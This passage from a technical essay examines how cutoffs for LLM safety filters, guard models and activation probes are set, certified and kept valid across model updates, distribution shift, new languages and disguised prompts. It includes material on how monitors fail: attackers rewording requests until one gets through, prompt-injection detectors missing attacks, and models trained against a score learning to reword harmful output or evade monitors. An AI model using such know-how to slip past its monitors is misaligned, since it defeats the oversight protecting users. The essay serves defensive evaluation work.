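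GPT-4o's scores were too coarse to get close to a 1% limit on false positives. Two neighbouring cutoffs gave false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1.5%, so the limit forced the stricter one. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o for this use. They also ran it with some randomness in its answers and averaged three runs, which gave 105 different scores and caught 73.2% of harmful emails at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random caught 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random number, which would be hard to explain to a person whose message the system blocked.

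*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses randomness differently, to stabilize the cutoff itself. It divides the sample into batches and takes a randomly weighted average of the losses in each. In the paper's tests on LLM answers, this cutoff varied less between samples than the standard one, and the error rate stayed closer to the limit. The correction is larger, though, because the formula divides by the number of batches plus one instead of the number of items plus one. With 1,000 items in 50 batches, the correction alone takes up 2 percentage points of a 5% limit.

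### Certifying a judge that gives only a verdict

A judge that answers only "block" or "allow" has no cutoff, but its instructions affect how strict it is. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies Learn then Test to those instructions. Its first method, CPS, has software write a pool of candidate instruction sets using training data. It then tests each set on held-out attacks, with Bonferroni's correction, and keeps those whose miss rate it can certify as below the limit. Of these, it selects the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. If none passes, it returns nothing. Because of the correction, larger pools require more attacks. By the formula above, certifying one set of instructions at a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 attacks, while certifying any set from a pool of 20 takes at least 117.

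Rewriting failed instructions and retesting them on the same attacks would, after enough rounds, fit the instructions to those attacks and invalidate the guarantee. The second method, CRISP, limits the information that the rewriting process receives from the held-out attacks. It calculates a bound on the miss rate from training data and uses the held-out attacks to check whether that bound is conservative enough. If the check passes, the process receives only that result. If it fails, the process receives a rounded estimate, and the failure uses up part of the permitted chance of error. The search stops when none is left. In tests on four datasets of attacks, including attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions, the certified instructions consistently stayed within the limit. Looser limits let more harmless requests through.

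### Certifying the guard model's own score

A guarantee covers only the quantity that the operator measured. In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a guard model scores each statement as an LLM writes it, and the software deletes any statement whose score indicates too much risk and has the LLM try again. A statistical bound limits the average risk of the finished text. In tests on two sets of harmful requests, every approved setting stayed below the 10% limit.

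But Kang and colleagues define risk as one minus the guard model's score for "safe". The certificate therefore limits the guard model's risk score, which may be far from how unsafe people would find the text. Repeated attempts make this worse, because the software has the LLM try again until its output gets a low risk score. If the guard model misses coded threats, they are among the texts that get through. To certify a limit on actual harm, the operator would have to run the whole system, have people label a sample of its final output, and calculate the bound from those labels.

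### When no cutoff can meet the limit

An operator may want to limit the share of harmful responses among those that users actually see. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that this can require withholding a large share of output however good the scorer is. If a share μ of all output is bad and at most α of the released output may be, the system has to withhold at least

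(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of everything it produces. A perfect scorer reaches this minimum by withholding only bad output.

In the running example, μ is 2%. To lower the share to 1%, a perfect scorer would have to block 101 of 10,000 responses. The actual scorer needs a cutoff of about 1.96 and blocks about 350. To reach 0.1%, a perfect scorer would have to block 190, but the actual one has to block about 4,900, nearly half of all responses. Only a better scorer or a less harmful language model would let the operator meet these targets while blocking fewer responses. A larger labelled sample wouldn't, because these figures are already calculated with both distributions known exactly.

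Kotte tested the theory on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, using six open models and error limits of up to 20%. The most effective of three methods certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, score and limit. All 80 stayed within their limits on test data. Most of the others failed certification because the models were wrong much more often than the limit allowed.

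### When new traffic differs from the sample

Every guarantee so far depends on new items coming from the same source as the sample. Bista and colleagues show that if the distributions of harmless items in the sample and in new traffic differ by at most ε, the false-positive rate can rise from α to as much as α + ε. Here ε is measured in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. If 10% of next month's harmless messages are of a kind that the sample didn't contain, a guaranteed rate of 1% could rise to as much as 11%.

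When a cutoff is set on one dataset and used on another, the error rate can exceed its limit slightly or by a wide margin. Bista and colleagues set BERT's cutoff on one collection of legitimate emails to allow at most 1% false positives, but the rate on another collection was 2.1%. Wan and Yang set cutoffs on ordinary photographs with a limit of 0.5%, then applied them to satellite images, where one detector flagged 57% of the normal images. Setting a new cutoff on 3,000 satellite images reduced this to 0.2%, but the detector then caught only 29% of attacks, down from 84%.

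If the operator knows how the mix has changed, weighting the sample can partly correct for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control still works if each sampled item is weighted by how much more or less common such items have become. If chemistry questions have doubled as a share of traffic, each one in the sample counts twice. This assumes that the same text would still get the same label, and it can't help with kinds of text that the sample lacks.

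Another option is to adjust the cutoff as results come in, but the operator often learns whether an output was bad only if the system released it. Kotte proves that with such limited feedback, no method that releases any output can guarantee the error rate of what it releases under every possible change. In 16 tests that moved a cutoff from one dataset to another, both a fixed cutoff and a self-adjusting one broke the limit 14 times. A monitor that also received the correct answers for withheld output never broke it, because it could wait to release more until the evidence justified doing so. A safety team could get similar information if people labeled random samples of both blocked and passed responses.

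Adversarial users break the assumption in a more basic way, because they choose their requests according to what gets through. Suppose a filter has a true miss rate of 5%. If each rewording of a request is like a new draw from the sample, an attacker who rewords it 14 times has a 51% chance of getting at least one version through, even though the filter still misses only 5% of individual attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often.

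Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to attacks the operator can list in advance. For example, an operator could test 20 rewordings of every harmful item and count the item as missed if any of them gets through. The guarantee then covers an attacker who tries those 20 kinds of rewording, but not one who invents another kind. Limits on false positives are more robust, since disguising harmful requests doesn't change the scores of harmless ones. Attackers could still undermine such a limit by getting their own messages into the sample of supposedly harmless items, which would raise the cutoff.

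Like calibration, a limit on the overall rate may not hold within each part of the traffic. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 1% in all ten of its user groups, an operator needs at least 528 harmless items per group, or 5,280 in total.

### A guaranteed rate still needs a reason

None of these methods gives a reason to choose 1% or 5%. In the running example, a 5% limit on misses requires a cutoff of 0.36, which blocks 36% of harmless responses and implies that a miss is 178 times as bad as a false positive. A 1% limit on false positives implies a ratio of about 3.5, although the two limits sound about equally strict. Whoever sets the limit has to defend one of these ratios, or one between them, based on the consequences of each kind of error.

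The choice of which error to limit also determines which error increases when the sample is small. With 1,000 harmless items, the Neyman–Pearson rule raises the cutoff to keep the false-positive rate safely below 1%, which typically lets through about 20 more harmful responses per 10,000 than a cutoff based on the exact distribution would. With 1,000 harmful items and a 5% limit on misses, the rule lowers the cutoff instead, and the system blocks about 450 more harmless responses.

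## What happens to a fixed cutoff when the scorer or the inputs change

The evidence for a cutoff comes from one scorer and one sample of text. Either can change while the cutoff stays where it is, because a developer updates the model or because users start writing about other things. Suppose the operator in the running example has set a cutoff of 2.326, which flags 1% of harmless responses, and an update turns every score s into 0.4 + 1.3s. The responses keep their order, so AUROC stays at 0.921. But a response now reaches the cutoff if its old score was at least

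(2.326 − 0.4) / 1.3 = 1.48,

and 6.9% of harmless responses scored that high. The table adds an update that moves the scores the other way.

| New score | AUROC | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses caught | Cutoff that would restore 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (no update) | 0.921 | 98 of 9,800 (1%) | 74 of 200 (37%) | 2.33 |
| 0.4 + 1.3s | 0.921 | 678 of 9,800 (6.9%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 3.42 |
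| −0.4 + 0.8s | 0.921 | 3 of 9,800 (0.03%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 1.46 |

Strict cutoffs are affected most, because a bell curve thins out quickly in its tail, so a small shift there multiplies the share of responses beyond the cutoff. A cutoff of 1.645 flags 5% of harmless responses, and the update in the middle row would raise that to 16.9%. This is 3.4 times the original rate, compared with 6.9 times for the stricter 1% cutoff.

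### Cutoffs frozen across model updates

Activation probes are especially vulnerable to this problem because they read the internal states of an LLM that its developer may replace at any time. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of 16 public updates to open models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained linear probes on the old version to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and set a cutoff that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe weights and cutoff to the new version. They repeated the test for two of the updates on a second set of prompts, which gave 18 cases. Each result is an average over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one part to set the cutoff and another to test it.

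Most of the nine cases in the first phase compare a base model, which only continues text, with a version trained to follow instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The second phase covers nine updates, nearly all to models that could already follow instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of these updates and fell by at least half in one. The table shows a selection from both phases.

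| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
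| OLMo-2-7B, base to its first round of instruction training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second round of training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the Mistral case in the top row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17.4 is higher than the ratio of those two rates because it is an average of the ratios from many splits. AUROC fell by 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any of the 18 cases.

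In all ten cases where false positives at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, so an operator who tracked only detections would have thought the update had improved the filter. The filter no longer runs at the approved false-positive rate, but whether the result is worse depends on k, the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a prevalence of 2% and a k of 20, the drifted Mistral filter's errors would be as bad as about 2,320 false alarms per 10,000 prompts, slightly fewer than the 2,510 before the update. For an operator who chose a 1% false-positive rate because k is only 3.5, the total would triple, from about 520 to 1,630.

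The update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 is more worrying for safety because it halved the share of harmful prompts caught. This is only one case, so we can't tell from it how often updates have this effect.

The difference between the phases doesn't show that base models are the main source of trouble, because other things changed too. In the first phase the models received raw text, while in the second nearly all received the chat format they use in practice, and several updates changed the model's settings as well as its weights. Whether an update raises or lowers the false-positive rate can also depend on the probe's design, so the name of the update isn't enough to predict the direction. The update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than doubled the rate for probes that averaged over the user's message, but cut it by at least half for a variant that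 read only the last position of the prompt, with the layer chosen again.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model on three datasets. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with a general instruction dataset and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. Longer training didn't make this worse. They ran each fine-tune only once, so the exact figures could change with another run, but the gap between these two datasets appeared at all three training lengths. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. If so, operators should be especially quick to recheck the cutoff after safety training.

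### A check that needs no new labels

Most of the change comes down to two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for their values before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ for those after it. Shire and Kim's model predicts each new score as

μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

and counts how many of the predicted scores reach the cutoff. In the running example, μ₀ is 0, σ₀ is 1, μ₁ is 0.4 and σ₁ is 1.3, which gives exactly the update 0.4 + 1.3s.

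Predictions about the model were recorded before the second phase was scored. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the model matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. Many of these matches were easy because the rate had barely changed. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was right 77% of the time, compared with 41% for a version that allowed only the mean to change, so the change in spread matters as well as the shift in the mean. The model explains the change after the fact rather than forecasting it, because its means and spreads come from the same prompts as the false-positive rate.

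An operator can turn the idea into a warning by keeping the harmless prompts that set the cutoff T and running them through the updated model. If the scores follow bell curves, the false-positive rate has changed by a factor of about

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

In the running example, G is 6.9. Shire and Kim raised an alarm when G was at least 2 or at most 0.5. They tested this rule on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. On average across splits, the true rate had doubled or halved in about 103 of these combinations. The table compares four checks.

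| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| G, from the mean and spread of stored harmless prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts at or above the cutoff | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule flagged two of 156 combinations, and it needs labelled harmful prompts, which the other three checks don't. The test for any change catches nearly everything but raises an alarm after almost half of the harmless updates, because scores can change a lot without moving many items across the cutoff.

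A direct count is noisy because it relies on very few prompts. Of 1,000 stored prompts, only ten reach a 1% cutoff at first. If the true rate doubles, the expected count is 20 with a standard error of 4.4, so chance often keeps the count below 20. G uses all 1,000 scores and is less noisy, but it depends on the tail having roughly the shape of a bell curve. Both take one pass over the stored prompts, so an operator may as well calculate both.

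Comparing the old and new models' internal states is an unreliable way to check whether a fixed cutoff still works. After the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the false-positive rate more than tripled, even though the two models' internal states scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale.

### Resetting the cutoff

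If the rate has moved, the operator can reset the cutoff so that it again flags 1% of the stored prompts, using their new scores. In the nine cases of the first phase, this brought the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts, averaged over the splits, back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The operator has to protect the stored prompts from tampering, since a few planted prompts with very high scores can push the new cutoff far too high.

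The reset restores the false-positive rate but not the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches. For the Mistral update in the top row of the earlier table, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it at the old cutoff, and 35.1% at the reset cutoff. In most other cases, the share after the reset was close to or above its original value. An operator can measure this share only by running labelled harmful prompts through the new model.

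The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous conference submission, public since October 2026, that took cutoffs set for a 5% false-positive rate and reused them across the training stages of two other models. As in Shire and Kim's own work, the rankings held but the cutoffs drifted. In the submission, resetting a cutoff worked only with harmless inputs from the population on which it was originally set.

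The false-positive rate can change for one kind of prompt even when the overall rate is correct. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was replaced by Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's overall false-positive rate rose by only 17%, which would not count as damage under any check in the table. But the probe flagged XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts 2.2 times as often. A store of harmless prompts should therefore include separate groups for the topics where false alarms matter most.

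### What AUROC shows about an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, asked almost the same question but judged the answer by AUROC. Duan froze linear probes for four tasks, including detecting harmful prompts and personal information, and applied them to versions of two models updated in twelve kinds of ways. A fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more counted as a big drop.

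| Kind of update | Probes with a big drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | 0.8% to 3.3%, depending on the method |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 43% |
| The same fine-tuning on a quantized model | 54% |

The task mattered as much as the update. Probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of combinations, and probes for whether the model would refuse had one in 8%.

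By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cases was stale. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies chose their probes. Duan pooled results from six layers and read only the last token of each prompt, while Shire and Kim picked the layer that worked best on the old model and averaged over many tokens. At other layers, they also saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. But even for their fine-tuned models, the median fall was only 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037, and Shire and Kim can't explain the gap.

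Duan's check is worth keeping because it detects large falls in AUROC, which no choice of cutoff can fix. It can't show that a cutoff still works, though. Duan reports no false-positive rate at a frozen cutoff, so the low figures for quantization show that it largely preserved the ranking, but not whether a 1% cutoff still flagged 1% of harmless inputs. AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at strict cutoffs. For harmfulness probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

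Repairing a stale probe can likewise restore its AUROC without making the old cutoff reliable. Duan fitted a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using the same unlabelled prompts in both, and this restored AUROC for all 111 stale probes in a test of 216. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map on three groups of nine cases. The false-positive rate at the old cutoff was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map and in 13 with the other. An operator who repairs a probe this way still has to reset its cutoff.

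### One false-alarm budget, six cutoffs

Models trained separately on the same task and data can need very different cutoffs. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) trained small models to decide when an assistant that listens to a conversation should offer its user a hint. Each model scores every pause from 0 to 1, and about 12% of the pauses call for a hint. The task doesn't involve harm, but choosing a cutoff poses the same problem. The table gives the cutoff at which each of six models interrupts at 2% of the pauses that need no hint.

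| Model | Cutoff for 2% false alarms | Needed hints offered |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 | 74% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 77% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 | 66% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 | 55% |

The highest cutoff is more than three times the lowest, and the size of a model's cutoff does not indicate the model's quality. RoBERTa-large catches the most, and its cutoff is in the middle of the range. In the worst swap, using another model's cutoff lowered Gemma-3-270M's F1 by 28 points.

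The cutoffs were much more stable when the scorer stayed the same. Talukder and Haque chose a cutoff for each of 21 systems using one set of dialogues, then applied it to other dialogues from the same sources. This lost an average of 0.16 points of F1, and at most 0.41, compared with the best cutoff for those dialogues. So a cutoff can carry over very well to new data of the same kind, and the problem in the worst swap came from changing the scorer. An operator who replaces a guard model with a better one and leaves the cutoff at 0.5 makes the same kind of swap.

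### Why error rates differ between populations

A cutoff can also fail when the scorer stays the same but the inputs change. Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. A test's sensitivity is an average over patients, some of whom are much easier to diagnose than others, so it depends on who is tested. Ransohoff and Feinstein drew attention to this in 1978, in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*. If researchers develop a test on very ill patients and healthy volunteers, it will look better in their study than in a clinic, where many patients have a mild form of the disease and many others have a different illness with similar symptoms.

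In 1992, Lachs and colleagues found that the same dipstick test for urinary infections, read by the same rule, performed differently in two groups of patients. It detected 92% of infections among patients whose symptoms had already made an infection seem likely, and 56% among the others.

Harmful text varies in the same way. Suppose that half of the harmful responses are blatant, with an average score of 3, and half are veiled, with an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff of 2.326 catches 75% of the blatant responses and 9% of the veiled ones, or 42% overall. If the veiled share grows to 80%, the overall rate falls to 22%, even though the score distribution for each kind is unchanged. False-positive rates likewise change when more of the harmless traffic sounds dangerous.

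Spectrum effects also limit when an operator can rely on the correction for prevalence. If harmful requests become rarer because the clumsy ones have stopped, the remaining ones will be harder to catch, and the corrected probabilities will be wrong. But groups can also differ by chance, without a spectrum effect. The resampling of depression questionnaires showed that samples from a single population can give very different "best" cutoffs.

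### New topics, longer prompts and disguised requests

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how much error rates change for detectors of prompt injection, the hiding of an instruction in a document or email so that an LLM will follow it. The study tested three released detectors and an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B, whose score was its probability of answering "Yes". It set each cutoff to flag 1% of 399 ordinary harmless prompts and kept that cutoff fixed for all other tests. The attacks in the last two columns try to change the LLM's task and contain nothing harmful in themselves.

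| Scorer | Harmless documents flagged | Harmless prompts with suspicious words flagged | Attacks missed in ordinary prompts | Attacks missed in documents | AUROC for attacks in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 54.8% | 69.3% | 0.42 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 14.5% | 19.2% | 53.2% | 69.3% | 0.63 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 2.7% | 13.0% | 83.7% | 96.7% | 0.59 |
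| LLM judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 31.2% | 80.5% | 0.91 |

A cutoff based on 399 prompts is set by about four high scores, so the true rate could easily have been 2% instead of 1%, but sampling error can't explain rates of 40% or 46%. On documents, ProtectAI-v2 also gave attacks lower scores than harmless text more often than not, which no cutoff can fix.

The judge's AUROC on documents was still 0.91, yet it missed four attacks in five. Biswas attributes this entirely to the cutoff. The cutoff was too high for documents, since it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones instead of 1%. But a new cutoff would probably recover only part of the loss, because a judge with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks when few false positives are allowed. If the scores for attacks and harmless documents followed bell curves with equal spread, a judge with an AUROC of 0.91 would catch only about a third of the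 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Prompt length also matters. The Gemini probe that missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts had a cutoff that Kramár and colleagues chose on short prompts, by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates. Training on long prompts would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold, so the team redesigned how the probes combine their readings. They also made every test set differ from the data they used to choose the cutoffs, so their published error rates include the extra errors from applying a cutoff to unfamiliar text, which a random split would have hidden.

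Disguised requests are a harder test. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to score how harmful a prompt is from a Llama model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. They fixed the cutoff at 0.5, then changed harmful and harmless prompts alike in each test so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the disguise or the language. The last column shows the result of moving the cutoff using labels from the new prompts.

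| Prompts | AUROC | F1 at the old cutoff | F1 at a new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| WildJailbreak, a collection with many disguised requests | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that cutoffs fail before rankings, because F1 fell further than AUROC did. The table only partly supports this. On WildJailbreak, F1 fell by 0.366, and moving the cutoff recovered 0.105 of that. The rest must come from worse ranking and from a different share of harmful prompts, which affects F1 but not AUROC. After they weighted both collections to be half harmful, a cutoff chosen on the original prompts reached 0.790 on WildJailbreak and the best possible one reached 0.796, so the cutoff had hardly failed in that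 comparison.

Their results for strict cutoffs are worse. A cutoff set to allow a fixed share of false positives on the original harmless prompts caught 3% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, while one set the same way on WildJailbreak would have caught 25%. This fits the arithmetic of the running example. A cutoff in the middle of the range, where F1 is usually highest, can still work after a change that makes a cutoff in the tail useless.

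After some changes, no cutoff can reliably separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. When Luo and colleagues wrote all the prompts in simple codes, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. An operator who receives such inputs needs to decode them before scoring or use another scorer.

### New languages

Translating a test set may change how harmful the text is as well as how a model reads it. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) avoided this by translating only the user's request. The guards they studied judge whether an AI agent's next action, such as sending an email, is safe. They kept the action, the agent's earlier steps and the correct label the same in all 1,220 cases, so any change in the verdict must come from the language of the request.

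Most of the 19 guards used a cutoff of 0.5 on a combined score. The table shows how much the error rates of a few guards changed, in percentage points, when the request changed from English to another language.

| Guard | Change in false-positive rate: German | Change in false-positive rate: Amharic | Change in true-positive rate: German | Change in true-positive rate: Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
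| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.7 | +5.0 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +0.3 | +2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −0.7 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −7.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −7.6 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions, and all the clear losses in detection were in guards with fewer than 10 billion. An operator who tested only in English would see neither problem. Rewording the request in English had much less effect than translating it, so the guards were reacting mainly to the language rather than the wording. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a stricter cutoff, requiring the maximum score of 1 before blocking, translation reversed more verdicts in most of the unstable guards.

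The largest models' verdicts barely changed across languages. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no statistically clear change in German, French or Turkish. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, including Amharic, but it also gave the same verdicts when it didn't receive the request. Its stability here shows that it ignored the request, so it isn't evidence that the model understands Amharic.

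Averages understate the effect on particular users. With one instruction in Turkish, TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, went from blocking 12% of the associated actions to 92%. A user who wrote that instruction would have found the agent almost unusable, but the overall false-positive rate for Turkish rose by only 2.8 points.

Giving each language its own cutoff is sound but needs many labels. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, a 2026 workshop paper on classifying text in low-resource languages, recommends it and advises against setting a cutoff on pooled data, because good overall figures can hide poor results in some languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested this approach on tasks such as recognising the purpose of a request, where a system answers if its confidence is above a cutoff and otherwise passes the item on. When the cutoff was set in English,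 the error rate exceeded the permitted level in many other languages. It was still too high in 47% of trials when each language had its own cutoff, set on 83 labelled items.

To be 90% confident that at most 5% of the system's answers are wrong, an operator needs at least 45 answered items with no errors (ln 0.1 / ln 0.95, rounded up). At a cutoff of 0.99, no language in that dataset had more than 26, which is too few to support that claim. Operators with too few labels in a language could translate the text into English before scoring it, send more of it to human reviewers, or at least publish that language's error rates separately.

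### Responses from a model trained to lower the score

A fixed cutoff is hardest to keep valid when a developer uses the score as a training signal, as in Safe RLHF. Training then favours whatever lowers the score, which includes making responses less harmful and exploiting the scorer's mistakes without reducing harm.

Researchers first studied this with rewards, where the risk is that a model learns to score well without getting better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The score from the small reward model kept rising. The score from the large one rose at first and then fell. If d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point (the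 square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence), the large model's score followed

d × (α − β × d) for picking the best of several responses, and
d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward models and differ between the two methods. When the language model picks the best of several responses, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and any further optimisation makes the responses worse while the measured score still improves. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

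A cutoff fails in a similar way. In the running example, a cutoff of 1.0 catches 168 of 200 harmful responses. Suppose training leaves the number of harmful responses at 200 but teaches the language model to word half of them so that they score like harmless ones, with an average of 0. The cutoff still catches 84% of the other half but only 16% of the reworded ones, so it catches 100 of the 200. The number of harmful responses that reach users rises from 32 to 100. Meanwhile, the number of flagged responses falls from 1,723 to 1,655, which could be mistaken for a small improvement in safety.

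Some recent evidence suggests that models can learn to evade a monitor. Shire and Kim cite work in which fine-tuning taught a model to evade monitors that were not used in training, but only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They also cite reinforcement learning experiments in which monitors that judged single tokens were highly vulnerable, while probes that took the highest reading or weighted the tokens by attention remained robust. The scorer's design therefore seems to affect how quickly training degrades it. Results on cost models are consistent with some over-optimisation. The cost model that Peng and colleagues trained against rated more of their Alpaca model's responses as safe than GPT-4 did, though the two mostly rated responses to different prompts.

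Training against a score can still reduce harm a great deal, as it did in Safe RLHF. But Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model each round, which gave them a chance to correct the mistakes the language model had begun to exploit.

Checks on stored harmless prompts can't detect this problem, because the scores of harmless text haven't moved. G would stay at 1, and resetting the cutoff on those prompts would not change it. The operator has to have people label a random sample of the responses that pass. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 4 harmful responses before the training and about 12 after it.

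## Carrying a cutoff over to a new scorer

When an update changes the scores, the operator needs to find the new score equivalent to the old cutoff. Exam boards face this problem whenever they issue a new version of a test. Students who sit an admissions test in different months answer different questions, and one set is usually a little easier. Equating adjusts for the difference in difficulty by converting scores on one version to the scale of the other. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a reference chapter for testing specialists, traces the standard formulas to the early 1920s.

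For a safety filter, the old and new scorers are like two versions of a test, and the responses are like the students. The operator runs both scorers on a fixed set of responses, called an anchor set. Exam boards can rarely give every student both versions. Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, points out that this doubles the testing time and that tiredness or practice can affect results on the second version. Boards often give each version to a different group instead, with a block of questions shared between them, and then need strong assumptions to tell whether lower scores come from a harder test or a weaker group. An operator can avoid those assumptions because running one scorer on a response doesn't affect the score the other gives it.

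### Mean, linear and equipercentile conversion

Let c be the old cutoff. On the anchor set, let m₁ and s₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, and m₂ and s₂ those of the new scores. Mean equating assumes that the update moved every score by the same amount:

new cutoff = c + (m₂ − m₁).

Linear equating also allows for a change in spread, by keeping the cutoff the same number of standard deviations from the mean:

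new cutoff = m₂ + (c − m₁) × s₂/s₁.

Equipercentile equating uses only the ranks. It finds the share of anchors that score below c on the old scale and picks the new score that has the same share of anchors below it.

In the running example, an update turned every score s into 0.4 + 1.3s. This raised the mean score on harmless anchors from 0 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.3. Before the update, the cutoff of 2.326 flagged 1% of harmless responses.

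| Method | New cutoff | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the cutoff alone | 2.326 | 6.9% |
| Mean | 2.326 + 0.4 = 2.726 | 3.7% |
| Linear | 0.4 + 2.326 × 1.3 = 3.424 | 1.0% |
| Equipercentile | 3.424 | 1.0% |

With harmless anchors, the equipercentile method is the reset that Shire and Kim used for their probes. It also works when the update changes the scale nonlinearly, which a linear method can't correct for, but it needs a larger sample. Strict safety cutoffs are at an extreme of the scale, which is where the methods differed when Kolen compared them on two versions of a mathematics test that more than 3,000 students had taken. The methods agreed in the middle of the scale, but few students score at the extremes.

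Suppose the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.9 and follow bell curves. With 100 harmless anchors, linear equating then puts the new cutoff at 3.42 with a standard error of 0.14, which usually keeps the false-positive rate between 0.7% and 1.3%. The equipercentile method needs about 1,000 anchors for the same precision, because only the highest few scores determine the 99th percentile. If each scorer had scored a separate random sample, even linear equating would need about 600 responses per scorer. Linear equating loses its advantage if the tail isn't shaped like a bell curve, because adding anchors doesn't correct the error from assuming the wrong shape.

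Errors can also build up over a series of updates, as Kolen warns about long chains of test versions. If an operator draws 100 new anchors for each of ten updates and always converts from the previous version, the standard error more than triples, and the false-positive rate could easily be from 0.4% to 2.4%. Keeping the same anchors avoids this, because ten conversions on one set give the same result as a single conversion from the first scorer to the last.

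### Why prediction gives the wrong cutoff

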